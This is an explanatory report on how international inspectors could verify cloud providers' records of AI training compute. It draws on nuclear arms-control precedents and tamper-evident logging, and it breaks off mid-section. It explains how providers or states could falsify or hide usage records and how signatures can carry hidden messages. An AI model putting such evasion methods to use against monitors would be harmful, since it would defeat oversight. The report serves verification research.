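# How foreign treaty inspectors could trust a cloud provider's records of computer use

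## What would inspectors receive, and what would they need to trust?

An international limit on AI training is a proposed treaty in which states would agree to bar anyone on their territory from training an AI model with more than a set amount of computation. Computation is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication or addition. Regulators have so far set thresholds at 10^25 FLOP, in the EU's AI Act, and at 10^26 FLOP, in a 2023 US executive order that President Trump revoked in 2025.

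Runs of that size need thousands of accelerators (chips built for AI computation, such as GPUs) working together for weeks or months, and many developers rent them from cloud providers. To bill its customers, a provider keeps usage records showing which customer used which hardware, for how long and at what charge. An inspectorate, the international body that would check compliance with the treaty, could ask for these records and search them for any customer that used enough accelerator time for a forbidden run.

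Cloud providers' records are appealing mainly because they already exist. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a short brief for policymakers, lists the amount and allocation of computing resources among the properties of AI development that outsiders could verify now or soon. It predicts that verification between rivals will begin with self-reporting and cryptographic audit trails, because sophisticated methods built into the chips would take a few years to develop and spread. The drawback is that inspectors would be reading records that a company inside the inspected state produced on its own machines. The host government (the one with legal power over the provider and its data centres) may also have reasons to want those records to show low computer use.

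Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argued for using providers as record keepers. From privacy policies and interviews with commercial providers, they concluded that record keeping is highly feasible because providers already collect data for billing, maintenance, fraud detection and legal duties. They also judged that customers would find it very difficult or impossible to alter the billing data, such as the hardware requested and the hours used. This is much more reassuring for a national regulator who worries about customers and can treat the provider as a helper than for treaty inspectors, because under a treaty the provider may be the one cheating, and it can alter its billing data whenever it likes.

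### Talks and proposals as of December 2026

No treaty of this kind was in force in December 2026, and nothing the US and China had announced by then would limit training or admit inspectors. In September the two governments issued nearly identical statements agreeing to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents (quoted in ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The dialogue was also to cover sharing testing methods (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After the presidents met in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side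 has explained how that would work in practice (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

Researchers have proposed going much further. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing power and that an independent auditor verify the disclosures. Companies would then move computing power away from research that makes models more capable. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a runaway speed-up of AI progress, by about a year. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest that it may be good to begin with domestic regulation and extend it to other countries later. The accounting would be similar in both settings, but a national regulator can get a search warrant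 or prosecute a company that lies to it, while a treaty inspectorate has only the access that the treaty grants.

### From a rented hour to a paid invoice

Suppose a customer rents one accelerator from 10:00 to 11:00. The natural unit of measurement is the accelerator-hour, which is one accelerator allocated or used for one hour. Heim and colleagues found that no major provider publishes its exact procedures for allocating, measuring and invoicing use, so the process described below is generic and real systems will differ in detail.

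| Step | What it produces | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler | A decision to give this customer a particular accelerator from 10:00 to 11:00 | Provider |
| Allocation log | An entry with the account, the machine, the accelerator and the start and end times | Provider |
| Meter | A quantity, here one accelerator-hour, sometimes with power draw or chip activity | Provider, partly through counters that the chip maker designed |
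| Rating software | A charge, worked out from the quantity and the customer's contract price | Provider |
| Invoice | A total for the billing period | Provider, though the customer can dispute it |
| Payment | A transfer between bank accounts | Customer and banks |

The scheduler is the software that matches requests to free machines. In billing, "rating" means putting a price on measured use. The metering system is the hardware and software that measure use and turn the measurements into usage records and bills.

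The provider runs nearly all of this process. Outsiders are involved only at the end, when a customer reads the invoice and a bank transfers the money, and by then much of the detail is gone. A bank can confirm that a developer paid a provider $140 million in March, but not whether the money bought accelerator-hours, storage or software, or which chips were used. The allocation log is far more useful to an inspectorate than the invoice because the log links hours to particular machines, but nobody outside the company normally sees it.

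Invoices are even less informative under two common arrangements, reserved capacity and internal use. Heim and colleagues note that providers bill on-demand machines by periods ranging from seconds to hours, while reservations run from days to months. A customer with a three-month reservation pays for all of it, busy or idle, so the bill doesn't show whether or how the customer used the machines. Several of the largest providers also train their own models on their own hardware, and they have no customer to invoice for that work. Heim and colleagues would apply their scheme to these companies too, because a developer could otherwise escape it by relabelling its use as internal provision. For internal use, inspectors would have to rely on allocation logs alone, with no paying customer who might object to an error.

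The loss of that customer matters because commercial bills stay reasonably accurate when the customer and the provider have opposed interests. A customer who is billed for too many hours complains, and a provider that records too few loses money. Under a treaty limit, both could want to hide a forbidden run. Both would then gain from a low figure, and they could settle the difference elsewhere, for instance through a higher price on another service. Heim and colleagues observe that many leading developers either are large providers themselves or have a close partnership with one, so the trust needed for this kind of cooperation would often already exist.

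### From accelerator-hours to FLOP

A training limit counts operations and a bill counts hours. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, give the standard conversion:

FLOP = peak rate × utilisation × seconds × number of accelerators

The peak rate is the number of operations per second the chip could perform if it never had to wait. Utilisation is the fraction of that peak the chip achieves on the job. It is well below one in large training runs because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

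Suppose a provider has 100,000 accelerators, each with a peak rate of 10^15 FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, each performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second, so a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million accelerator-hours. The provider has 72 million accelerator-hours in a 30-day month and 876 million in a year. Finishing the run in a month would therefore take 96% of the fleet, and it is hard to imagine that going unnoticed. Spread over a year, the run would occupy 7.9% of the fleet, or some 7,900 accelerators, about what one large customer might rent. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs 6.9 million accelerator-hours, or 0.8% of the year's capacity.

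Of the four terms, utilisation is the one that inspectors would have most trouble pinning down. The number of accelerators and the seconds are both in the allocation log, and both affect the bill. The peak rate is on the chip maker's data sheet, with the complication that many accelerators run about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit and a bill does not show which the customer chose. Utilisation need not appear in the billing data at all, since the customer pays the same for a busy hour as for an idle one. It depends on the customer's model, software and skill, and the result moves in direct proportion to it:

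| Utilisation | Accelerator-hours for 10^26 FLOP | Share of the example provider's year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 139 million | 15.9% |
| 40% | 69 million | 7.9% |
| 60% | 46 million | 5.3% |
| 100% | 28 million | 3.2% |

A bill for 69 million accelerator-hours could come from a training run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP by a team that uses the hardware inefficiently, or from one of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP by a team that uses it very efficiently. If the limit is 10^26 FLOP, inspectors can't tell from the bill alone whether the run exceeded it.

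There are several ways to estimate utilisation, but none is very satisfying. Avellar and Grunewald would use a default value where nobody has measured it, which favours any developer whose utilisation is higher than the default. Providers can also read activity counters on the chips, or infer activity from memory traffic, traffic between machines or electricity use. But Heim and colleagues caution that power use does not rise linearly with performance, and customers could modify their jobs to mislead some of these measurements, though this would probably slow the jobs down. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) still lists predicting utilisation and power draw from a description of a job and a cluster as an open research problem.

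Published estimates can vary for similar reasons. Heim and colleagues estimate that 10^26 operations would take around 60,000 Nvidia H100 accelerators for 90 days at 34% utilisation. With the round peak rate of 10^15 operations per second used above, the same inputs give about 1.6 × 10^26 operations. Their figure presumably assumes a lower peak rate or leaves some margin. A 60% gap between two reasonable calculations would be a serious problem in an accusation of treaty violation, though it is harmless in a policy paper.

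Inspectors could avoid guessing utilisation by assuming it is 100% and treating the result as an upper limit. If the reported hours and peak rate are accurate, a customer with fewer than 28 million accelerator-hours cannot have reached 10^26 FLOP at this provider. Heim and colleagues think that totals of allocated hardware are useful mainly as upper limits. This method would produce many false alarms. A customer who spent 30 million hours answering users' questions with a finished model, or training a dozen small models, would cross the threshold without having used 10^26 FLOP to train any one model. A developer could also stay under the threshold at every provider by training part of a model at one and continuing at another. For that reason, Heim and colleagues want the rate of use recorded as well as the total, and Avellar and Grunewald think that providers would need to share information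 with each other.

Even with a perfect total of computing hours, inspectors would need a rule for which hours count toward which model. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue for counting everything a project spends, including abandoned attempts and the training of any "teacher" model whose outputs the final model learned from. They cite as a warning DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose reported direct cost of less than $6 million left out the stronger model that had helped to teach it. They accept that developers will sometimes have to estimate, and ask for itemised reports that justify each estimate and exemption. Usage records help because they include the hours spent on a teacher model, but the labels that would link those hours to the final model come from the developer.

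### Four questions about one record

Suppose the inspectorate receives this entry: customer 4417, 1,024 accelerators, 3 March, midnight to midnight, 24,576 accelerator-hours, $49,152. Before relying on it, inspectors would want to know who made it, whether anyone has changed it since (integrity), whether it was true when written (accuracy), and whether other entries are missing from the file (completeness). These three properties are easy to confuse, and a method that secures one may not secure the others.

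Cryptography works well for checking authorship and integrity. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string called a hash, often 256 bits long. Changing a single digit in the file gives a completely different hash, and with a sound hash function nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A provider could therefore send the inspectorate only the hash of each day's records. The hash would act as a commitment, fixing the records on that day without revealing them. When the provider hands over the records months later, inspectors can recompute the hash and compare. A digital signature adds evidence of authorship. The signer keeps one key secret and publishes a matching one. The signer uses the secret key to compute a signature from the file, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature fits this exact file and was made with the secret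 key.

Neither tool shows whether a record matches what happened in the data centre. If the metering system records 512 accelerators while 1,024 are running, the signature on the false entry will still verify. It shows inspectors only that a holder of the provider's key signed the number. A component or organisation whose honesty every later check assumes is called a root of trust, and for ordinary billing records it is the provider.

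To test accuracy, inspectors need something to compare the entry with, and the comparison is weak evidence if the same people control both sides. In Avellar and Grunewald's scheme, the provider compiles the logs, calculates each customer's FLOP, adds up the jobs and checks the sum against total billed hours. This should catch honest mistakes, but not a provider that entered the same false figure in both places. Avellar and Grunewald concede that most of their methods depend to some degree on documents that the inspected company could falsify.

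Completeness is even harder to check, because a missing entry leaves nothing to examine. Inspectors can start from the total number of hours available. The example provider's 100,000 accelerators have 72 million hours between them every 30 days, and the records should show each hour as rented, used internally, idle or under repair. The provider must explain any hours left over. Baker and colleagues call this approach compute accounting. They would check that declared uses add up to an expected total, estimated from instruments such as power meters. (Heim and colleagues use the same phrase more loosely, for any estimate of how much computation a customer consumed.) Baker and colleagues distinguish this from two related tasks, confirming that the declared jobs were what the developer said and making sure that no hidden data centres exist. A provider's books can help with the accounting and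 a little with the confirmation, but they can't help inspectors find a data centre that the provider never mentions.

A gap of 1% in the example provider's records for a year would be 8.8 million accelerator-hours, more than a 10^25 run needs. The longer version of the reallocation proposal, by Dean and Larsen (2026), includes a sample of the database that AI companies would keep, listing the type of work, user, chip and GPU-hours for every job. One line shows 96,000 hours of research on a single chip type. Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method would withstand determined cheating, but they argue extra measures could hold the error to about 6%. If that were 6% of all accelerator-hours, the gap would be 53 million hours a year at the example provider. At 40% utilisation, a cheat could fit 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP into that gap, so the records could support a limit of 10^26 at this one provider,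 but not 10^25. At 60% utilisation, the gap would hold 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, and the records could support neither limit.

### Where falsity can enter

A usage record can mislead an inspector in at least six ways.

- Nobody recorded the use. An engineer might start a job on machines that the scheduler lists as under repair, so that the allocation log has no entry and every later step has nothing to work on.
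- The meter is wrong. It may have a bug or a bad clock, or someone may have told it to report nine hours for every ten. Every charge calculated from it will be wrong in the same direction, and the books will still balance.
- The hours are right and the customer's name is wrong. Ten shell companies with 6.9 million hours each look quite different from one developer with 69 million. Heim and colleagues warn that customers can fake much of the identity information that providers collect, and they compare the splitting of large jobs to the way money launderers break up bank deposits to stay under a reporting threshold.
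- Someone changes a true record afterwards, perhaps when an inspection is announced.
- The provider keeps different versions for different readers: one for the customer, say, and another for the inspectorate. Each can carry a valid signature, and neither has changed since the provider issued it.
- The hardware itself is undeclared. A declared facility is a data centre that the state has reported to the inspectorate, and accelerators may sit in an unreported hall of one or in an entire data centre that nobody reported.

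Hashes and signatures help detect later changes to the records if the inspectorate received the hash before the change. They also help detect when different readers received different versions, if the readers compare their copies. They do not help with the other four problems.

### Three adversaries

How useful a check is depends on who is trying to defeat it. Three kinds of provider are worth comparing, and they differ mainly in how many other people they can get to lie with them.

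The corner-cutting provider wants to make money and has no plan to break the treaty. But careful metering costs money, and asking awkward questions could drive away a customer who spends hundreds of millions of dollars. So the provider will leave internal jobs unlabelled, put off fixing a meter that undercounts, and accept a shell company's paperwork at face value. It might alter an embarrassing log, but it will not keep a second, false set of records, because that would take many employees and expose its managers to prosecution for a fairly small gain.

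The deceiving provider will spend heavily to hide a run. It controls every step from the scheduler to the invoice, so it can write software that produces false but consistent logs, and sign them with its real keys. It can also recruit the customer and stage what visitors see. US prosecutors alleged something similar in a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. As Avellar and Grunewald recount the case, the accused allegedly set up non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, in place of machines already smuggled to China, and one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald rate checks on providers' allocation and billing records as only moderately effective, and say a sophisticated actor could get around them. But the provider does not control everyone it deals with.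 Its bank and electricity supplier keep their own records, its staff may talk, and its own government would punish it if it were found out.

A state-backed provider can get help from the host government, which can tell the bank and the electricity company what to write and register shell companies with convincing histories. The government can also threaten employees who might talk to inspectors, find reasons to delay a visit, use its intelligence services to tamper with equipment, and build undeclared data centres. Baker and colleagues require verification methods to work even against states determined to conceal violations. They think states could eventually develop such methods, plausibly in several independent ways. But they expect that a determined state could get around both the checks built into chips and those that rely on separate monitoring devices until research and testing have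 advanced substantially.

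## How have earlier treaties handled data supplied by the inspected side?

Arms control inspectors have worked with data from the inspected side for decades, and two cases are especially useful here. The first is the seismic station, an earthquake sensor that one state would place on another's soil to detect nuclear tests. Its designers worked out how to stop the host from forging the data. The second is the accounts that nuclear plants keep for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civil nuclear material does not go into weapons. The inspected side writes these records itself, as a cloud provider would.

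### Seismic stations on the host's soil

In early 1963 the US and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides argued about how many on-site inspections to allow each year. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that Khrushchev offered three and the US wanted seven. They never agreed, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

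Instruments could replace some visits, but many would have to be placed inside the inspected country. Sandia National Laboratories' *Verification of Arms Control Treaties* (1989) stated that they would need to be 100 to 1,000 kilometres apart for a total ban or a very low limit on explosive power. Sandia, a US weapons laboratory, had built an unattended station for this purpose in the late 1970s.

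The host could easily interfere with data leaving its own territory. Sandia's station therefore sent a short authenticator with each one-second block of readings, calculated from that block and a secret key stored underground. The readings themselves were unencrypted, because no government wants foreign equipment sending coded messages out of its country. The host could read the data immediately, but without the key it could not work out the right authenticator for an altered block. Anyone who tried to raise the equipment from its borehole would destroy the key.

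With a single secret key, the host still had to trust the other side for a while. Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia, explained why in the conference paper *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (1985). A host that had the key in advance could forge messages, so it would get each key only after the message had been sent. Until then, it couldn't check that the coded part contained nothing extra.

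Public-key cryptography removes the delay. In Simmons's example, the station takes a 48-bit reading, adds 16 zeros and encrypts the whole string with a secret key. The host has the matching public key from the start, so it can decrypt the string and see the reading and the zeros before forwarding the message. But it can't forge one, because a string it invented would decrypt to gibberish, with only a 1 in 65,536 chance of ending in 16 zeros.

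The inspecting state could still forge a record of an explosion if it kept a copy of the secret key, and a host caught in a real test could claim that this had happened. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Nuclear Command and Control* describes one remedy, having the equipment generate its own keys after both sides have sealed it. *How to Insure That Data Acquired to Verify Treaty Compliance Are Trustworthy* (Simmons, 1988) proposed chaining together two or more authentication channels. Each party contributes one channel and needs to trust only that one. Forging a record would require every party to collude, and an outside arbiter could rely on the result. All the parties could read all the data at any time.

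Simmons called this a complete technical solution, which seems fair for the problem he had set himself. But he assumed that a data acquisition system already existed and considered only later interference, such as forging, altering or resending its data. So his scheme can show that the data came from the system unaltered, but the physical design has to ensure that the data is accurate. Anderson describes seismometers in a steel tube set in a concrete-filled drill hole, where they would probably detect anyone digging towards them. A cloud provider's meter has no comparable protection, because it counts events that other software reports, and someone can feed it false events without touching the meter.

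Inspectors also have to interpret genuine data. Sandia compared one explosion and one earthquake near the Nevada Test Site to test a theory that explosions would stand out from earthquakes at high frequencies. Above 20 Hz, only the earthquake's signal exceeded the background noise, the opposite of what the theory predicted. A genuine bill for 69 million accelerator-hours is similarly ambiguous, because it does not show whether the customer trained one huge model or many small ones.

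### A message hidden in the signature

Simmons also found that an inspector's sensors could reveal what the host needed to hide. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons 1998) describes a plan the US was considering in 1978 to shuffle missiles (100 of them, in Anderson's account) among 1,000 silos while letting the Soviet Union verify the number of missiles. A Soviet sensor in each silo would report "missile" or "no missile", with a signature that the US could not forge. The plan depended on hiding which silos were full, but ten extra bits in a sensor's message would be enough to identify its silo among the 1,000.

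Many signature schemes use a fresh random number each time, so one message has a vast number of valid signatures. Anderson explains that a dishonest device can try random numbers until ten agreed bits of the signature encode the silo's number, which takes about 1,000 attempts. The signature is still valid, and the host sees nothing wrong with it.

Simmons's 1985 paper contains a method with much more room. It uses a signature scheme by the cryptographer Taher ElGamal, with a public prime number *p*, a public base *w* and a secret key *u*. To sign a message *m*, the signer picks a random *r*, calculates *x* = *w*^*r* (mod *p*), and finds the *y* that satisfies

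*m* = *ux* + *ry* (mod *p* − 1)

The signature is the pair (*x*, *y*). A cheat puts a secret message in place of the random *r*. An accomplice who knows *u* can then recover it, as long as *y* has an inverse, by rearranging the equation:

*r* = (*m* − *ux*) / *y* (mod *p* − 1)

With the toy values *p* = 23, *w* = 5 and *u* = 3, a signer can sign the message 10 and hide the number 7 in the signature (17, 13). Anyone can confirm that the signature is valid, but only someone who knows *u* can easily extract the 7. With realistic key sizes, the hidden message can be as long as the open one.

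By 1998, Simmons estimated that the most popular signature schemes could hide a couple of hundred bits in each signature. If an inspectorate's device signed usage records inside a data centre and could also read a customer's 256-bit encryption key, it could leak the key in two signatures. The host government would therefore want a scheme in which each message has only one valid signature. Anderson recommends such deterministic schemes when hidden messages are unacceptable, and gives RSA as an example.

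The missile plan never went ahead. Klaus Schmeh's *Revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), a blog post based on Simmons's account, reports that the US dropped the plan because of its cost, and that experts had approved the protocol before Simmons saw it. One of Schmeh's readers doubts parts of the story, including which missile it concerned, but the mathematics does not depend on those details.

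### Authentication for the inspector, certification for the host

In arms control, certification is how the host satisfies itself that equipment will not reveal secrets or disrupt the site. Authentication is how the inspectors satisfy themselves that the equipment and its data are genuine. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron's *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* starts from the requirement that both parties trust the same system.

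In arms control, "authentication" has a broader meaning than in ordinary computing. *Authentication in Arms Control* (Tolk 2015) uses the term to include confidence that the hardware and software report accurately. Inspectors also need to know that the data came from the specified equipment in the agreed time window, and that nobody altered them afterwards. A provider's signature on a billing file would meet only part of this standard.

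The two processes interfere with each other. If the host takes the equipment into a private room to look for hidden transmitters, the inspectors can't be sure what comes out, and the host has the same worry about the inspectors. One solution is for one side to build several identical devices and let the other choose which to dismantle. If the builder rigs one of ten devices and the other side dismantles nine at random, the rigged device has a one in ten chance of going into service. If the builder rigs more than one, the other side will dismantle at least one of them. Anderson reports that designers proposed such "cut and choose" protocols for the seismic stations.

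This works best for a simple device that engineers can take apart and understand completely. A modern accelerator has billions of transistors, and a metering system includes a lot of software that the provider changes all the time. A small separate recorder would be much easier for both sides to examine.

### How inspectors use a nuclear plant's books

IAEA safeguards begin with states declaring the amounts and locations of all nuclear material on their territory, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023). Each plant's operator keeps a ledger, and the state sends the IAEA reports based on it. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary*, inspectors then compare the ledger with operating records and supporting documents, such as weighing records and delivery receipts. After that, they count items, weigh containers and take samples for the IAEA's own laboratories.

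Inspectors also test the operator's instruments. They watch the operator calibrate them, ask it to measure reference materials whose values the IAEA already knows, and take samples for independent analysis. Inspectors can also check some records against physics. A reactor's logs show how much heat it produced, which helps inspectors calculate how much plutonium it should contain. They could similarly compare a data centre's recorded hours with its electricity use.

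The main arithmetic test is for material unaccounted for (MUF), the difference between what the books say should be present and what the operator finds when it takes stock. The Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted for* gives the formula:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the stock at the beginning of the period, X is everything added, Y is everything removed, and PE is the stock at the end. Suppose a plutonium reprocessing plant starts the year with 100 kg, receives 800 kg, ships 790 kg and finds 104 kg at the end. Its MUF is (100 + 800 − 790) − 104 = 6 kg.

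Whether 6 kg is alarming depends on how accurately the plant can measure. MUF should be zero for sealed items that the operator can count, and any other result needs investigating, but some difference is normal for liquids and powders. The IAEA's expected error (one standard deviation) for closing the balance is 0.2% at a uranium enrichment plant, 1% at a plutonium reprocessing plant and 25% at a separate waste store. The example plant took in 800 kg, and 1% of that is 8 kg, so a MUF of 6 kg is unremarkable.

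Eight kilograms is also the amount of plutonium that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb. Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution and inspectors accept a false alarm in 5% of years. They would then investigate any MUF above about 13 kg. An operator who removed 8 kg would trigger an investigation only 26% of the time. The chance of detection would reach 80% only if the operator took about 20 kg. Inspectors can add up MUF over several periods to look for a slow loss, but measurement errors accumulate too.

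This assumes that the operator reports its measurements honestly. An operator that took 30 kg could overstate the final stock by 30 kg, and the MUF calculated from its books would look normal. This is why the inspectors' own measurements matter. If the operator spread the overstatement over 10 of 100 containers, inspectors who measured 20 containers at random would have about a 90% chance of measuring at least one with a false record. They can also return the next month and measure more.

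The IAEA also compares each shipment one plant reports with the receipt another plant reports, including across borders. If the shipper records 100 kg and the receiver measures 95 kg, someone has to explain the 5 kg difference. Such comparisons are more convincing when the two plants answer to different governments, because no single government can order both plants to report the same number.

### Figures fixed before the inspector calls

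IAEA "mailbox" declarations require a plant operator to report its figures before it learns of an inspection, so it can't adjust them in response. Boyer, Gordon and Jo (2006), in *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections*, describe a system in which the operator declares its plant's status to the IAEA every day through a secure electronic mailbox. Some fuel fabrication plants and similar facilities had used mailboxes for two decades by then. Boyer and colleagues proposed combining them with cameras and random visits to detect undeclared production at enrichment plants.

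Suppose an operator plans to process ten extra containers on Tuesday. It must submit Tuesday's figures before it knows whether inspectors will come. Declaring the containers reveals the extra production, but if the operator omits them and inspectors come, they may find more material than the declaration allows. The method works only if the operator cannot edit a figure after sending it. Daily hashes of a cloud provider's logs would commit the provider to its records in the same way. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) proposes a related system of cryptographic commitments for tracking warheads without revealing sensitive data about them.

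Random visits could be quite effective against a long training run. If a forbidden run lasted 90 days and inspectors came on 12 random days in the year, at least one visit would have about a 97% chance of falling during the run. But the inspectors might not notice anything. Extra uranium containers are hard to move in an hour, whereas an operator can stop a computation in seconds and start an innocent one in its place. Inspectors would need to capture what the machines were doing before anyone at the site knew they had arrived.

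Inspectors can sometimes use a scale or detector that the operator owns, by splitting its signal as close to the sensor as possible. The operator keeps using the original signal, while a sealed unit belonging to the inspectors signs and stores a copy. Later changes to the figures in the operator's computers do not affect the copy. The operator could still distort the data before the split, for example by miscalibrating the scale or putting something else on it, so inspectors also need their own reference materials and samples.

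*Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, by the blogger nacicankaya, proposes a similar approach for AI data centres. It describes network taps built around passive optical splitters, which divide the light in a cable without complicated electronics. Each side would use processors that it alone trusts, and each could watch the other's processors.

### What has worked, and what has failed

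Some monitoring technology has a good record. Ten units of a Sandia video system for unattended nuclear sites completed reliability tests at the IAEA that simulated two and a half years of operation, and none lost any surveillance. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the US installed inspection equipment at a site in the Soviet Union. A working global network also monitors for nuclear tests. Australia alone hosts 21 of its facilities, according to the Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust*.

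In 1996, Sandia's *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* recommended using public-key methods to sign data at all critical stations in the treaty's monitoring network. *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations* added that commands sent to the stations also needed authentication. Someone who can send a false command may be able to change how a sensor works, and the sensor will then put a valid signature on misleading data. Metering software that accepts remote updates would have the same weakness.

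The test-ban treaty has not entered into force, and *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* judged in 2023 that it was not on track to do so. Inspectors therefore can't use the treaty's power to visit the site of a suspicious signal. An AI agreement could likewise leave inspectors with good records but no right to follow up on an anomaly.

Inspectors can't find an undeclared nuclear plant just by checking the material accounts of declared ones. Such checks would not have been enough to find the undeclared weapons programme that Libya agreed to abandon in 2003, or the suspected reactor in Syria that Israel bombed in 2007, both of which Anderson notes.

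Paper records have also been forged or altered. At Sellafield, Britain's main nuclear reprocessing site, people forged waste documents. In 2007, US government investigators set up a fake company and obtained a genuine licence to buy radioactive isotopes. They then altered the quantity on the licence and used it to order dozens of gauges containing radioactive material. A supplier who checked the quantity with the licensing authority would have caught the change. Inspectors could catch a cloud provider's altered invoices in the same way, by getting copies directly from its customers.

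Adding more checks does not always help. In August 2007, US Air Force staff mistakenly loaded six missiles with live nuclear warheads onto a plane and flew them from North Dakota to Louisiana. The warheads were missing for 36 hours. Anderson lists five checks that should have caught the mistake: one by storage handlers, two by ground crew, one by a control centre and one by the navigator. If each check independently missed one mistake in ten, all five would miss only one in 100,000. But people assumed someone else had looked, and the airmen had replaced the official procedure with an informal checklist. A provider's internal audit, external audit and government inspection could also fail together, particularly if all three start from the same allocation log.

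Some safeguards may never have been very good. *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes* (2020), a paper by vulnerability assessors, reports that they often find "security theater", measures that give a false appearance of protection, including in international nuclear safeguards. The paper concedes that such measures can deter some cheats for a while and help build trust. They would be a poor basis for deciding whether a rival had trained a forbidden model.

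### What carries over to computer use

The methods earlier treaties used to protect data can easily be applied to data centres. A small recorder could generate its keys after both sides had sealed it, sign its readings with a deterministic scheme and let the host read them. Daily commitments, random visits and comparisons of records from organisations with different interests would also work in principle. For example, an inspectorate could match a chip maker's shipments abroad with a data centre's receipts, as the IAEA matches shipments and receipts of uranium.

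Accelerators are fairly easy to account for because they are separate objects with serial numbers. A facility that declares 100,000 accelerators should have exactly that many, apart from any with documented repairs or transfers, and inspectors can ask about even one that is missing. Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that controls on chips are easier to verify than controls on data or algorithms because chips are physical assets.

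Computation is much harder to verify than uranium, mainly because inspectors who doubt a figure can usually measure the uranium again but can't re-measure the accelerator-hours used last March. The run may have left a trained model, but inspectors can't tell from the size of the file how many operations went into it, and the developer can copy or delete it. Inspectors could rerun a declared job, but that would not uncover a job that the provider left out of its records. They would need to collect independent evidence while the machines were running, and no later visit could fully make up for a gap in that evidence.

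A clock can measure time far more precisely than a plant can measure plutonium dissolved in acid, so an honest provider's accounts of accelerator-hours should balance much more closely than a plant's plutonium accounts. Even at the 1% standard for plutonium reprocessing, the accounts would help inspectors enforce a high limit on the size of a run. At the example provider, a 1% error is 8.8 million accelerator-hours a year. A run of 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation takes 69 million hours. With the same 5% rate of false alarms, inspectors would almost certainly notice if that many hours were missing, but they would notice the 6.9 million hours for a run of 10^25 FLOP only about one time in five. These odds apply only if inspectors have a trustworthy measurement of use to compare with the books, just as they compare a nuclear plant's books with a physical stocktake.

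Outside observers can help less with checking computer use than with detecting nuclear tests. An underground explosion sends waves through the earth to stations in other countries, but a training run may look from a distance like any other large use of a data centre. Harack and colleagues conclude that other states can't reliably learn the details of a state's computations without its cooperation. They judge that compliance with rules on data centre computations can't be verified today, but could be after about five years of serious effort, including installing special-purpose hardware.

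That hardware would give the host more reason for its old fear of espionage. A seismic station records ground movement, which has few other uses, but a device that monitors an AI cluster closely enough to identify a training run may also pick up trade secrets or military work. Daley argues that each additional measure of assurance may expose strategically valuable information, and that better AI makes this worse because it can infer more from the same data. A host might therefore accept a record of hours but refuse a record of network traffic, even though inspectors would learn much less from the hours alone.

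## Would anyone notice if a provider changed its records later?

If inspectors begin to suspect in September that a customer carried out a forbidden run in March, the provider has had six months to edit the records. Daily hashes sent to the inspectorate at the time would expose any edits, but inspectors would need a day's complete file to check even one entry, and a provider is unlikely to readily disclose all its customers' activity. A tamper-evident log, built so that later changes leave evidence, lets inspectors check a single record and confirm that each day's log continues the one before.

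### From a chain to a tree

The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain. The provider hashes the first record, joins the result to the second record, hashes that, and carries on in the same way:

*C*(*n*) = H(*C*(*n* − 1) ‖ *X*(*n*))

*X*(*n*) is record number *n*, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two strings end to end. Each value of *C* depends on every record so far and on their order, so if the provider changes record 5, *C*(5) and every later value change.

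A chain is slow to check. To confirm that record 5 belongs to a chain of a million records, an inspector has to work through every later record. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, calculated that checking one random event in a log of 80 million would take 40 million hashes on average, or about 800 MB of data. They think chains are practical only for small logs, or where every auditor already receives every event.

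A Merkle tree needs far less data. The provider hashes each record, then hashes the hashes in pairs until only one is left, called the root. With four records, the tree looks like this:

```
               root = H(h12, h34)
              /                  \
     h12 = H(h1, h2)       h34 = H(h3, h4)
       /        \             /        \
     h1          h2         h3          h4
     |           |          |           |
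  record 1   record 2    record 3   record 4
```

The provider signs the root together with the number of records and the time. The inspectorate would receive and keep this small signed statement, called a signed tree head.

An inclusion proof shows that a particular record is in the log. Suppose an inspector has the root and wants to check record 2. The provider shows the inspector record 2 and supplies h1 and h34. The inspector then:

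1. hashes record 2 to get h2,
2. hashes h1 and h2 together to get h12,
3. hashes h12 and h34 together, and compares the result with the root.

If the provider has altered record 2, the result will not match. The inspector never sees records 1, 3 and 4.

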